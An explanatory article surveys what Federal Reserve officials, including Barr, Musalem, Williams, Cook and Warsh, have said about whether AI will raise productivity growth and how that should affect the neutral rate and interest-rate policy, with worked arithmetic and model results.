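# What central bankers have said about AI and productivity growth

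## Why productivity growth matters to a central bank

Since 2023, officials of the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) have discussed whether artificial intelligence will make economies more productive. Most think it may, and most say they do not know by how much or when. All three banks aim to keep inflation at 2%, mainly by setting the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that other borrowing costs tend to follow. Productivity matters to them because it strongly affects how fast an economy can grow before inflation rises, and which interest rate suits that economy.

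### Hours, machines and output

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and officials who talk about "productivity growth" usually mean the yearly rise in it. That rise can have rather different causes. Give a warehouse twice as many forklifts and each worker shifts more pallets an hour, though nobody has found a better way to run a warehouse. Economists therefore keep a second measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined, and which they treat as a gauge of efficiency and technology. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the standard accounting links the two like this:

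growth in output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

If capital earns a third of national income and firms raise the equipment behind each hour of work by 3% a year, output per hour grows 1% a year with no gain in TFP. This matters for AI because data centres are capital. Some of what AI adds to labour productivity will come from firms installing more machines, and that part will fade when installation slows. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributed the recent US productivity pickup to automation and extra capital, and judged it "less likely to be very persistent" for that reason.

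Potential growth is the rate at which an economy can grow without pushing inflation up. It is roughly growth in hours worked plus productivity growth. If hours grow 0.5% a year and productivity grows 1.5%, potential growth is about 2%. If productivity growth rises to 2.5%, potential growth rises to about 3%.

If productivity grows 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, output per hour rises about 28% in ten years instead of about 16%. An hour of work then yields about 10% more than it otherwise would have, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the faster growth lasts.

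As computers and the internet spread, US productivity growth rose from around 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% after 1995, by the figures that the Fed's then vice chair gave at the time (Ferguson (2004), in *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms*). The economics writer Matthew Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, finds that the boom lasted about eight years and left output per hour 14% above its earlier trend, after which growth returned to its old rate. Anyone who expects AI to add a lasting percentage point to annual growth therefore expects something that computers and the internet did not deliver, even if US productivity growth has lately been well above its 2010s pace.

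### Two opposing effects on interest rates

Faster productivity growth is an argument for lower interest rates because it makes output cheaper to produce, but it also makes people and firms more eager to spend and borrow, which is an argument for higher rates.

The effect on costs is the easier one to see. Unit labour costs are what firms pay in wages for each unit of output. Take a worker on $40 an hour who makes 20 units in that hour, so that each unit carries $2 of wages. If pay rises 3.5% in a year and output per hour rises 1.5%, the wage cost of a unit goes up by about 2%. The rule of thumb is a subtraction:

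growth in unit labour costs ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

If productivity instead grows 2.5% and wages still grow 3.5%, unit labour costs rise only 1%. Labour is the largest cost across the economy, so this is disinflationary, meaning it tends to lower inflation. Inflation that had been at the central bank's 2% target would drift below it, giving the bank room to cut its policy rate.

The weak step in this reasoning is taking the wage figure as given. If workers who produce more later win pay rises of 4.5%, unit labour costs grow 2% again and the disinflation ends. Workers are better off, but the central bank no longer has a reason to cut interest rates. Firms may also keep the saving as profit for a while and leave prices unchanged.

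The second effect works through the neutral rate, also called the natural rate or r*, which is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Łukasz Rachel, an economist at University College London, described it on a Brookings podcast (2025) as "basically an anchor" towards which interest rates move when employment is full and inflation is under control. A central bank restrains spending when its policy rate minus inflation is above r*, and stimulates spending when it is below. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, compared r* to "a mythical beast" in a March 2026 speech. Nobody can observe it, so economists have to estimate it from the behaviour of the economy.

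In *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson (2026), gave two reasons why faster productivity growth can raise interest rates. Consumers who expect their incomes to grow faster may save less and spend more now. Capital also earns more when productivity is rising quickly, so firms want to invest more. Rates rise because there is less saving and more demand for it. Al Broaddus, who then ran the Richmond Fed, pressed the same argument on his colleagues in the late 1990s, as Wolman (2026) recounts in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*.

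Textbooks compress the saving side of this into one line, the Ramsey rule:

r* = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate that people expect for their incomes and consumption, and ρ (rho) is time discounting, the extent to which people would rather have something now than later. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes σ (sigma) as a measure of how much someone cares about smoothing consumption over time. A person with a high σ who expects to be much richer in ten years would like to spend some of that money today, and will borrow against it unless the interest rate is high.

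If ρ is 0.5%, σ is 1 and growth, g, is 1.5%, the neutral rate, r*, is 2%. If g rises permanently to 2.5%, r* rises to 3%, because with σ = 1 an extra point of lasting growth adds a full point to the neutral rate. Adding 2% for inflation, the neutral policy rate rises from 4% to 5%.

Setting σ to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but that value may be too low. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economics of AI automation, uses 1.5. It draws on a survey of published estimates in which the US average implies a σ of about 1.7. With σ at 1.5, an extra percentage point of growth raises r* by 1.5 percentage points.

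Paulson's own numbers are gentler. She paired three scenarios for long-run productivity growth with three values for the long-run policy rate, which she took from the projections of Fed policymakers and not from the formula. Subtracting 2% inflation turns them into values of r*:

| Scenario | Long-run productivity growth | Long-run policy rate | Implied r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% to 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
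| Medium | about 2.25% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| High | noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Between the low and medium rows, roughly one point of extra productivity growth goes with only 0.6 of a point on r*.

There are decent reasons to expect a looser link between productivity growth and r* than the textbook one. Paulson mentioned that demographics and the global demand for savings also move r*. Stephen Miran, as a Fed governor, argued that tariffs and other fiscal policy were pushing it down strongly, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026). Musalem noted that AI itself could lower r* if it displaces workers, because a smaller share of income would go to labour and inequality would rise.

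*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an extreme case in which AI automates most human labour and growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year. The interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. This scenario is far more drastic than anything in Paulson's table, but it shows that whether faster growth raises or lowers the safe interest rate depends on assumptions the one-line formula leaves out.

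Musalem explained that the effect on r* also depends on whether people expect faster productivity growth to last. If productivity jumps and people expect the gain to fade, they expect to be less well off later than they are now, so they save more and r* falls. If they expect productivity to keep growing faster, r* rises.

Suppose both effects operate at once, starting from a policy rate of 4%, inflation of 2% and an r* of 2%, so that policy is neutral. If productivity growth then rises permanently by one percentage point, with σ = 1 and wages slow to respond, inflation drifts down to 1% and r* rises to 3%. The unchanged policy rate of 4% is now 3% after inflation, which is neutral again, so nothing pushes inflation back up to target. The central bank would want to cut for a time. But once wages have caught up and inflation is back at 2%, the neutral policy rate is 5%, a point higher than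 at the start. Real economies will not adjust this neatly, and Fed officials disagree about which of the two effects should govern their decisions now.

### Demand can arrive before supply

That example assumed that productivity rises first and everyone then reacts. With AI, people may well react before the gain arrives. A company that expects AI to pay off in 2030 has to build the data centre, buy the chips and contract for the electricity years earlier, and the economy must meet that demand with the capacity it already has. Shareholders who feel richer because technology stocks have risen also spend more. Musalem likened the promise of AI to what economists call a "news shock", meaning news about the future that raises spending today. In February 2026 Jefferson said that AI could raise inflation for a time, unless monetary policy offsets it, even if it eventually adds greatly to what the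 economy can produce.

Another reason the payoff can be slow is that firms have to retrain staff, buy software and reorganise work before a new technology helps them much. This takes hours and money now, while the output comes later, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve.

AI appears to have raised demand moderately as of August 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* (2026) puts the 2024 capital spending of the five biggest investors in AI data centres at $200 billion and cites a projection of nearly $1 trillion by 2027, compared with about $5.5 trillion for all private investment in the United States. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housebuilding and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk as shares of the economy. Alisdair McKay, an economist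 at the bank, noted that a great new opportunity ought to raise total investment, but it has not. His colleague Cristina Arellano added that the neutral rate, r*, follows consumption more closely than investment, and technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. She still expected AI to push up the neutral rate, and possibly prices, in the short and medium run.

### Who is speaking, and in what form

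Committees set the policy rate at all three banks. The voters on the Fed's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) are the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Fed and, in rotation, four of the other eleven regional presidents. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, five of them Bank officials and four outside experts. The ECB's Governing Council consists of its six-member Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks.

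A speech by any one of these people is therefore not a decision, or even a hint of one, unless colleagues agree. Musalem, Paulson and Jefferson all included the usual notice that their views were their own. Speakers choose their subject and prepare the text in advance, so speeches are the best place to find a full argument about AI. In testimony, legislators ask the questions, and the person answering, often the head of the bank, has to account for the institution's policy. Press conferences after rate decisions are much like testimony, except that reporters ask the questions. US official texts of late 2026 call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order requires federal agencies to use the term, as Rugaber (2026) explained in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*.

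Minutes record what a committee discussed. The Fed's show roughly how many people held a view ("several participants") without naming them, so they help track how far a subject has spread. AI comes up more than 20 times in the minutes of the FOMC's June 2026 meeting, by the Minneapolis Fed's count, and came up once in those of June 2025.

Forecasts demand more of an official than any of these, because the official has to replace "may" and "could" with a number. FOMC participants submit forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and the policy rate four times a year. They don't submit one for productivity, so outsiders have to use the forecasts of long-run growth and the long-run policy rate to infer how much of an AI boom participants expect.

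## Whether AI will raise productivity growth: views at the Federal Reserve

Nearly all the Fed officials who have spoken about AI expect it to raise productivity growth eventually, but they differ over when, by how much, and whether it has already begun. Kevin Warsh, who followed Jerome Powell as Fed chair in 2026, is among the more hopeful. Rugaber quotes him in November 2026 as saying that growth could stay "substantially higher than the long-run average" if AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, is the most reticent. Even in a speech about productivity booms, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), he said he would "avoid speculating about the potential of AI for now."

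### Early optimism, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024, Fed governor Lisa Cook was optimistic that AI could boost productivity but also saw a risk to jobs, according to investingLive's *Fed's Cook* (2024). A few days later she gave a speech in Atlanta, which the Federal Reserve (2026) lists as "Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Path Ahead for Productivity". In July 2025, she described AI as "permeating every corner of the economy" in *AI - a Fed policymaker's view* (2025).

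Philip Jefferson's *AI and the Economy* (2025), a November speech in Frankfurt, argued that AI raises productivity by letting workers finish in moments what used to take minutes or hours. It may also help firms with harder problems, such as planning deliveries. His main evidence was a study of customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. Agents with an AI tool resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and novices gained much more. Jefferson gave no figure for the whole economy. He said AI had probably caused some of the recent change in productivity growth, but that it was hard to tell how much.

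Jefferson cited a survey in which 46% of American workers used generative AI at work by mid-2025, and about a third of those users did so daily, which makes daily users about 15% of workers. By a rough calculation, if all of them got the 14% productivity gain found in one occupation, and got it in everything they did, national output per hour would rise by about 2%. If AI sped up only a quarter of their work, the rise would be about 0.5%. The study behind the 14% figure dates from 2023 and AI tools have improved greatly since, so the figure may now be too low. But any such gain raises the level of productivity once. Growth will stay higher only if more people keep taking up AI or the tools keep improving.

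### Productivity growth picked up before AI spread

US productivity growth averaged about 2.4% a year over the three years to spring 2026, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. Paulson put the average at 2.6% for the couple of years before March 2026. After three years, growth of 2.4% a year leaves output per hour about 2.7% higher than growth of 1.5% would.

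At his press conference on 10 December 2025, Powell named AI and automation as contributors to continued productivity growth, according to a summary by the investment research firm Yardeni Research (2026). Reporters asked him about the subject again in January and March 2026. In late May, Musalem named eight colleagues who had recently commented on it, including Governor Christopher Waller, who had done so in 2025.

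Productivity growth sped up before most companies had adopted AI, which makes it hard to credit AI for the change. Michael Barr's *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), a February speech by the Fed governor, traces the faster growth to the pandemic. Workers were scarce, so firms bought labour-saving technology. People also started far more businesses than before, and young firms that survive tend to be more productive than older firms and push them to improve. Barr thought AI might have helped more recently. But only 17% of businesses told the Census Bureau in December 2025 that they were using it, as did about 30% of those with more than 250 employees. AI use is far from universal, although a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms found 88% using it for at least one purpose.

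The pickup also looked less secure by the spring. Productivity grew strongly in the middle of 2025, but according to Musalem's figures, growth then slowed to 1.6% in the last three months of the year and to half that, 0.8%, in the next three. Two quarters prove little because productivity growth is erratic. Williams noted that the year-over-year rate has ranged from −2% to 7%, around a long-run average of just over 2%.

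Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, told Axios in late May 2026 that companies "say they haven't seen the productivity yet", even though the statistics show a surge. She contrasted this with the 1990s, when firms could see gains from computers before they appeared in the statistics. She was still optimistic and saw "green shoots". But if the companies are right about their own operations, most of the 2.4% has come from something other than AI.

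### What officials expect, and by when

Barr cited the most specific estimate, from a study by Francesco Filippucci and two colleagues. They added up the evidence on individual tasks and found that AI could contribute 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The top of that range would match the contribution of internet and communications technology in the late 1990s. Barr warned that other studies find much smaller or much larger effects, depending on how fast they assume the technology improves and businesses adopt it.

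The effect on output per hour could be bigger than the TFP figure, because firms usually invest more when technology improves. If capital grows at the same rate as output and earns a third of national income, each point of TFP growth adds 1.5 points to growth in output per hour. The study's range then becomes roughly 0.45 to 1.35 points a year.

Barr preferred to think in scenarios:

- **Gradual adoption.** AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a bit faster. Productivity growth matches that of the late 1990s and early 2000s or beats it, and most displaced workers find new jobs.
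- **A jobless boom.** AI agents and robots take over work so quickly that output soars while many people become unemployable.
- **A stall.** Training data, electricity or capital runs short, or firms lose patience. Any boost to productivity growth is modest and fades.

He thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best, without ruling out the others.

Barr added in a footnote that AI may raise productivity growth above what it would have been without AI, but not above its historical trend, because the effects of earlier innovations wear off. For example, if productivity growth would otherwise fall back to 1.5% and AI added 0.9 percentage points, growth would stay at its recent rate of 2.4% despite AI's large contribution.

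Paulson's three scenarios reflect the same doubt about what caused the recent productivity numbers. In her low case, firms cut costs and reorganised after the pandemic because labour was scarce and borrowing was expensive. Growth falls back to its 2010s pace once they run out of such savings. In her medium case, AI brings a surge lasting perhaps three to five years, after which growth settles near its post-war average. In her high case, AI permanently lifts growth above historical trends. She declined to say which case was most likely and expected it to take years to tell them apart.

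Neither Barr nor Paulson forecast that AI would add more than one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and neither did Daly, Jefferson, Musalem or Williams in their speeches. Barr's gradual scenario comes closest to such a forecast. By Williams's figures, productivity grew about 3% a year during the internet boom. Growth at that rate would be 1.5 percentage points faster than in the 2010s, but only 0.6 points faster than in the past three years. The meaning of a "one-point boost" from AI therefore depends on whether the baseline is the 2010s or the past three years.

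In *The AI Moment?*, a February 2026 speech, Daly stressed how slowly new technology raises productivity. Nearly 100 years passed between Michael Faraday's generation of electric current in the 1830s and the productivity boom from electrification. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor if they didn't also reorganise the factory floor. Similarly, she said, banks that use AI to review loan documents save time and money, but their process for making a loan stays much the same. AI research began in the 1940s and 1950s, so much of the wait may already be over. Still, most studies of the whole economy had found little effect from AI. Daly said it might be too early to see one, or generative AI might not be the invention that makes firms reorganise.

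Daly was no more definite by November. In her *Keynote Remarks* at Stanford's SIEPR Policy Forum (2026), she recalled that enthusiasts had predicted that AI would have a bigger effect than electrification, and said "right now it doesn't look quite there." But her chart plotted a ten-year moving average of productivity growth. Three years of strong growth would make up only three-tenths of that average, so the chart could hardly have shown an AI boom by 2026 even if one had started.

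Cook has been more willing to suggest dates. In February 2026 she said AI might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, gave the same range that month, according to Yardeni Research. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, quotes a September update in which Cook expected productivity gains to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", though too late to offset the price pressures of 2026. Both timetables can be right, because a gain of a few tenths of a point a year could lower firms' costs well before economists could detect it in noisy data. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* that three days after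 the update Cook voiced concern about when those gains would come.

Jefferson's view had also changed little. In November 2026, a year after his Frankfurt speech, he still called the timing and scale of the gains uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Over that year officials had added scenarios and rough timetables, but they had barely changed their basic judgement that AI will probably help, though they don't know when or by how much.

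### Why gains in firms may not show in the total

Musalem calls himself an optimist about AI and productivity. Economists at his bank have found that productivity rose in occupations where AI use became more common. But he gave two reasons why large gains in particular firms or jobs might have little effect on the national figures.

One is the J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, partly because of how it is measured. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes around AI. Statisticians count the hours of those ten but may not count the new processes as output, so measured output per hour falls by about 10%. Later the firm uses the better processes without spending more hours designing them, and measured productivity jumps, perhaps by more than the technology contributed. Barr cited evidence of this pattern among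 American manufacturers, where firms that adopted new technology lost productivity at first and the ones that persisted gained more later.

The economist William Baumol described the other reason in 1967. When one industry becomes more productive and its output gets cheaper, workers and money often move to industries that have improved less. Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work, split evenly between software and nursing care, where people always want one unit of software with each unit of care. An hour produces one unit of either, so the economy makes 50 of each. If AI doubles the software produced per hour, a third of the hours go to software and two-thirds to care to keep the two in balance, and the economy makes about 67 units of each.

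So doubling productivity in half the economy raises total output by a third. A second doubling raises it by only a fifth, and the next by a ninth, because fewer programming hours remain to be saved. Even if software took no time to write, output could not exceed 100 units of each, since every unit of care would still take an hour of work. Real consumers are more flexible, and Musalem noted that if they readily bought software in place of care, workers would move towards the improving industry instead. AI might also make care itself more productive. The effect therefore depends a good deal on how many kinds of work AI can do.

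### The recognition problem

Even if the gains reach the national figures, economists may need years to be sure that growth has changed for good. Staff at the St. Louis Fed used a method developed by James Kahn and Robert Rich, which assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth period and estimates the probability of each from the data. For the first quarter of 2026, it gave a 25% chance of high growth, which Musalem thought too low to base interest rates on.

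Williams said that productivity growth averaged around 3% a year from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s and again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and about 1.5% the rest of the time. Weighting those averages by the St. Louis odds gives an expected trend of just under 1.9% a year, well below the 2.4% the economy has recently recorded.

People at the time were slow to notice these shifts, which Williams calls the recognition problem. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend growth only gradually in the 1970s, then cut it sharply in 1979, many years after the slowdown began. Professional forecasters were several years late in recognising both the speed-up of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

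He doesn't blame the forecasters. Productivity data are so noisy, and statisticians revise them so much, that a sensible person should change their mind slowly. He showed this with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for separating signal from noise, which in this case works roughly like so:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1, and it should be smaller when the data are noisier. Williams's filter uses only past productivity figures, and it closely tracks what the Council and the professional forecasters believed at the time. Economists built the model more than 20 years ago, so it can't have been fitted to the later forecasts, which it has continued to match.

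Suppose that trend growth jumps from 1.5% to 2.5% and that each year's estimate closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The tenth is assumed to keep the arithmetic simple and is not Williams's estimate, and the example leaves out noise. The estimate is 1.6% after one year, about 1.8% after three and about 2.0% after seven, when forecasters have still recognised only about half of the change. Updating slowly also limits how far they overreact to a temporary rise. If growth had fallen back to 1.5% after two years, their estimate would never have gone above 1.7%.

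By this arithmetic, three years of faster growth are not nearly enough to show whether the trend has changed, or whether AI changed it. Daly suggests looking beyond the totals. In the mid-1990s Alan Greenspan, then the Fed chair, distrusted official figures that showed no speed-up in productivity growth, and found signs of faster growth in detailed industry data and in what executives told him. Later revisions showed that productivity growth had begun to accelerate before 1995. Daly recalled that San Francisco Fed staff walked factory floors at the time and found firms rethinking how they made things. The evidence from firms in 2026 is weaker. She cited a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which found that AI had had little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

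### The committee's long-run projections

According to Paulson, FOMC participants' median estimate of the long-run policy rate rose from about 2.5% before the pandemic to 3.1% in March 2026. If faster productivity growth explained all of that rise, the textbook rule with σ = 1 would imply an expected increase in annual productivity growth of about 0.6 percentage points.

The numbers are published without reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is about productivity. Barr is an exception, having explained that he modestly raised his long-run estimate of r* in 2025 because of higher productivity. But he attributed most of that gain to the pandemic and its aftermath, so his revision was not really a forecast of an AI boom.

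Participants also disagree more about the long-run policy rate than they did before the pandemic. Their estimates, excluding the three highest and three lowest, have spanned 0.7 percentage points on average since 2023, twice the pre-pandemic range. The range has narrowed a little recently. Paulson thought the wider disagreement was consistent with a committee that sees a wider range of possible outcomes for productivity.

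Paulson was more surprised by forecasters outside the Fed. Their forecasts of productivity growth over the next ten years vary widely, yet they broadly agree on the long-run interest rate, and their median estimate of that rate closely follows the FOMC's. She said they might have institutional reasons for giving similar answers. Perhaps many of them start from the Fed's published number. If so, their agreement is poor evidence that anyone outside the Fed knows how AI will affect productivity growth.

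## Whether AI justifies lower interest rates: the dispute at the Federal Reserve

Fed officials who agree that AI will probably raise productivity growth still disagree about how to set interest rates in the meantime. Before he became chair, Kevin Warsh argued that the coming productivity boom justified lower rates. Several of his colleagues replied that it is no reason to cut rates now and may require higher rates later.

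### The case for cutting

In November 2025 Warsh, a former Fed governor then at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" (quoted in The Stanford Review). He said the Fed should discard its forecast of weak growth and above-target inflation. In a December interview he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", according to GlobeSt (2026), and said that productivity gains come before wage gains. If so, a central bank need not worry about rising pay during an AI boom, because firms are getting more output for the money.

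The strongest argument for lowering rates is that the Fed may otherwise respond too late to an AI-driven rise in potential growth. Suppose the Fed believes that potential growth is 2% a year, when AI has in fact raised it to 3%. The Fed would mistake 3% growth for overheating and keep rates high to slow it, so people would lose jobs and pay rises for no benefit. Since economists need years to recognise such a change in the data, the mistake could last for years. Dudley (2026) rejects this argument in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates*, but summarises it as saying that the Fed should lower rates in anticipation because its forecasting models are based on data that predate AI.

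Warsh cites Alan Greenspan as a precedent. *Trump's Fed chair pick argues there's one key reason to lower rates* (2026) quotes the December interview, in which Warsh recalled that Greenspan, "based on anecdotes and rather esoteric data", had seen no need to raise rates, and that a stronger economy and more stable prices followed. Greenspan had reasoned that inflation was coming down even though profits were strong, unemployment was falling and wages were rising. An increase in output per hour of work could explain that combination.

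The argument also suited the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that the president wanted a Fed chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind", and Donald Trump named Warsh as his choice on 30 January. Fortune (2026) noted that Warsh's views matched Trump's wish for rate cuts but broke with Warsh's past as an inflation hawk, when he had objected to some of the Fed's efforts to push rates down after the 2007–2009 recession.

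### What Greenspan's Fed did

The Greenspan Fed held off on raising rates while the economy grew quickly, but as Musalem pointed out in May 2026, it didn't cut them to accommodate the boom either. It held the policy rate above 5% while core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from around 3% towards 2%. The policy rate minus inflation stayed above 3%.

The Fed held its rate while inflation fell by a point, so the real rate rose by about a point. Borrowers faced tighter policy even though the Fed had announced no change. That is roughly what a central bank should do if faster productivity growth has raised the neutral rate, whether or not that was the committee's reason.

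The Fed did cut interest rates in 1998, but Musalem attributes those cuts to a financial crisis that began in Asia, spread to Russia and Brazil and brought down the American hedge fund LTCM. The Fed began raising rates again within a year. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) reports six increases in less than a year in 1999–2000.

Greenspan also benefited from improving government finances, lower defence spending after the Cold War, expanding trade and a deep recession in Asia that made commodities cheaper. Musalem thinks these forces are now absent or reversed. The 1990s are therefore a decent precedent for not raising rates when growth is fast and inflation is falling, but a poor one for cutting rates when inflation is well above target, as it was throughout 2026.

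### The neutral rate and AI unemployment

Michael Barr said in a February 2026 speech that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He accepted that a lasting boost to productivity growth would let wages and output rise faster without adding to inflation, but argued that it would also raise the neutral rate. He added that data centres could push up electricity prices in the short run if the grid can't meet their demand.

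Philip Jefferson's view was a little closer to Warsh's. He said in February that strong productivity growth might help bring inflation back to 2%, but he thought persistent gains would probably raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily". In November, Rugaber reported, he said that lasting gains could push interest rates up over time even if inflation declined. If the real neutral rate rises by as much as inflation falls, lower inflation doesn't give the Fed room to cut rates.

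In Lisa Cook's view, AI may eventually justify lower interest rates, but only after a period in which it justifies higher ones. Companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, took this as a sign that the neutral rate may now be higher than before the pandemic. She thought it could fall later, once the productivity gains have arrived, or if AI shifts income towards well-off people, who tend to save more of it.

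Some evidence suggests that AI has not raised the neutral rate (r*) so far. Many estimates of r* have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used an event study of market reactions to news and found that AI news does not explain the increase. This method might miss beliefs that built up slowly. Still, the finding means Barr and Cook must rely more on theory than on market evidence for what AI has done to r* so far, and it doesn't test what will happen if the productivity gains arrive.

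Cook's other argument concerns unemployment, the usual reason for cutting rates. If AI displaces workers while output stays strong, she said, higher unemployment may not mean that the economy has spare capacity. Lower rates might then raise inflation without solving the problem. For example, if an employer now uses AI to do a programmer's work, cheaper credit will raise spending in general but won't bring that job back. The extra spending will add to demand for workers who are already scarce, such as heating and cooling technicians. In Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026), Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee recounted that employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, told him they could not hire these technicians because data centres were taking them all. Cook thought education and training policy might suit the problem better.

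### Musalem's three cases

Musalem sorted the arguments by asking where the productivity gains are: already here, expected later, or still waiting for cheap money to create them.

When productivity growth has already risen, interest rates can fall if people expect the gain to be temporary, but may have to rise if they expect it to last. Warsh's argument for low rates therefore becomes weaker the more transformative AI turns out to be.

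If people expect productivity gains that have not yet arrived, demand rises before supply. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* simulates what happens when people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year's time. Output growth and inflation both rose immediately, although the economy could not yet produce more than before. Musalem would restrain demand at first and cut rates later if the gains arrive and inflation eases. If the Fed cuts first and the gains never come, it is left with high inflation and a public that doubts it will ever bring inflation down to 2%. But the Fed may take years to be sure that the gains have arrived, and under Musalem's approach rates could stay too high until then.

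The remaining argument for low rates is that they would speed up innovation and so eventually lower inflation. Musalem accepted that spending on research and new technology responds to borrowing costs. But the argument requires faith that AI will deliver the expected gains and that the Fed can noticeably affect how much firms invest in it. Low policy rates could even lead investors who fear inflation to demand higher long-term rates.

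In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) apply the claim in a model based on the productivity J-curve. When the best available technology improves by 1%, firms raise their preparatory investment in training and reorganisation by about 7%. Measured TFP falls by about 0.4% at first, and inflation rises. If the central bank fights inflation aggressively, inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less, and hours worked rise by 0.6% instead of 1.4%. Firms adopt the technology at nearly the same pace either way.

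That result depends heavily on the assumption that the technology is almost useless without the preparation, which gives firms little reason to cut back on preparing when credit gets more expensive. But the paper also examines loans from large American banks. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI buildout than for the same banks' other borrowers, even though the suppliers' loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. These firms therefore don't seem to need low interest rates to keep investing.

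### Whether people see the boom coming

John Williams offered Warsh more support than Barr or Musalem did, though he didn't mention Warsh. Williams used the New York Fed's model of the economy to simulate a rise in trend productivity growth, and varied how quickly people recognise it.

When people in the simulation immediately recognise a lasting rise in productivity growth, they feel richer and want to consume more and work less. Real interest rates jump, while hours worked and investment fall. This does not look much like past productivity booms, which came with strong investment. The simulation fits history better when people learn slowly and at first treat each good year as a one-off. Consumption and investment then grow faster and real rates rise late. Because wages and prices adjust slowly, lower costs also hold inflation down for a sustained period.

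A standard model therefore produces the disinflation Warsh describes in the early years of a productivity boom that few people have recognised. Real rates still end up higher in the long run, however quickly people recognise the boom. They also rise earlier if firms must buy new equipment to get the gains, as they usually must with information technology. AI seems to fit this pattern because it requires data centres. Williams also noted that results vary between models. In simulations that Fed staff prepared in early 2000, demand outran supply and real rates had to rise sooner.

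Goolsbee made expectations the centre of his case. In May 2026 he asked whether the moment was more like 1995, when few people had recognised the productivity boom, or 1999, when everybody was celebrating it, as Axios reported. Economists at his bank published the details in September. Their model has households, firms and slow-moving wages and prices, but no capital equipment. The central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule, a formula for setting the policy rate:

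policy rate = r* + 2% + a × (inflation − 2%) + b × (output gap)

The output gap is how far output exceeds the level consistent with stable prices, and a and b are positive weights. The original Taylor rule keeps r* constant, but the Chicago Fed economists let it vary. They then raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year for ten years.

In one run, the extra growth surprises people every time, so they don't spend in advance and r* does not change. Inflation falls, and under the rule the policy rate is about 0.75 percentage points lower throughout the boom. In the other run, everyone foresees all ten years of it. Inflation and the output gap respond about as much as in the first run, but people try to spend their future income now, so r* rises and the policy rate has to be about 0.5 points higher.

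| Simulation | What people expect | Inflation | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | They recognise the boom slowly | Falls for a sustained period | Real rate rises late |
| Williams | They recognise it at once | Falls by less than 0.1 points | Real rate rises at once |
| Chicago Fed | The growth keeps surprising them | Falls | Policy rate about 0.75 points lower |
| Chicago Fed | They foresee all of it | Falls about as much | Policy rate about 0.5 points higher |

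The two Chicago results differ by 1.25 points, and almost all of that gap must come from r*, since the other terms in the formula are nearly the same. If the effects add up in proportion, the Fed should cut rates when people foresee less than about 60% of the extra growth and raise them when people foresee more.

The economists also modelled a central bank that ignores the change in r* and waits for inflation to appear. Inflation rises, the economy overheats much more, and the bank eventually raises rates further than if it had moved early. Warsh's supporters warn against recognising a boom too late, but in this scenario that delay leaves rates too low.

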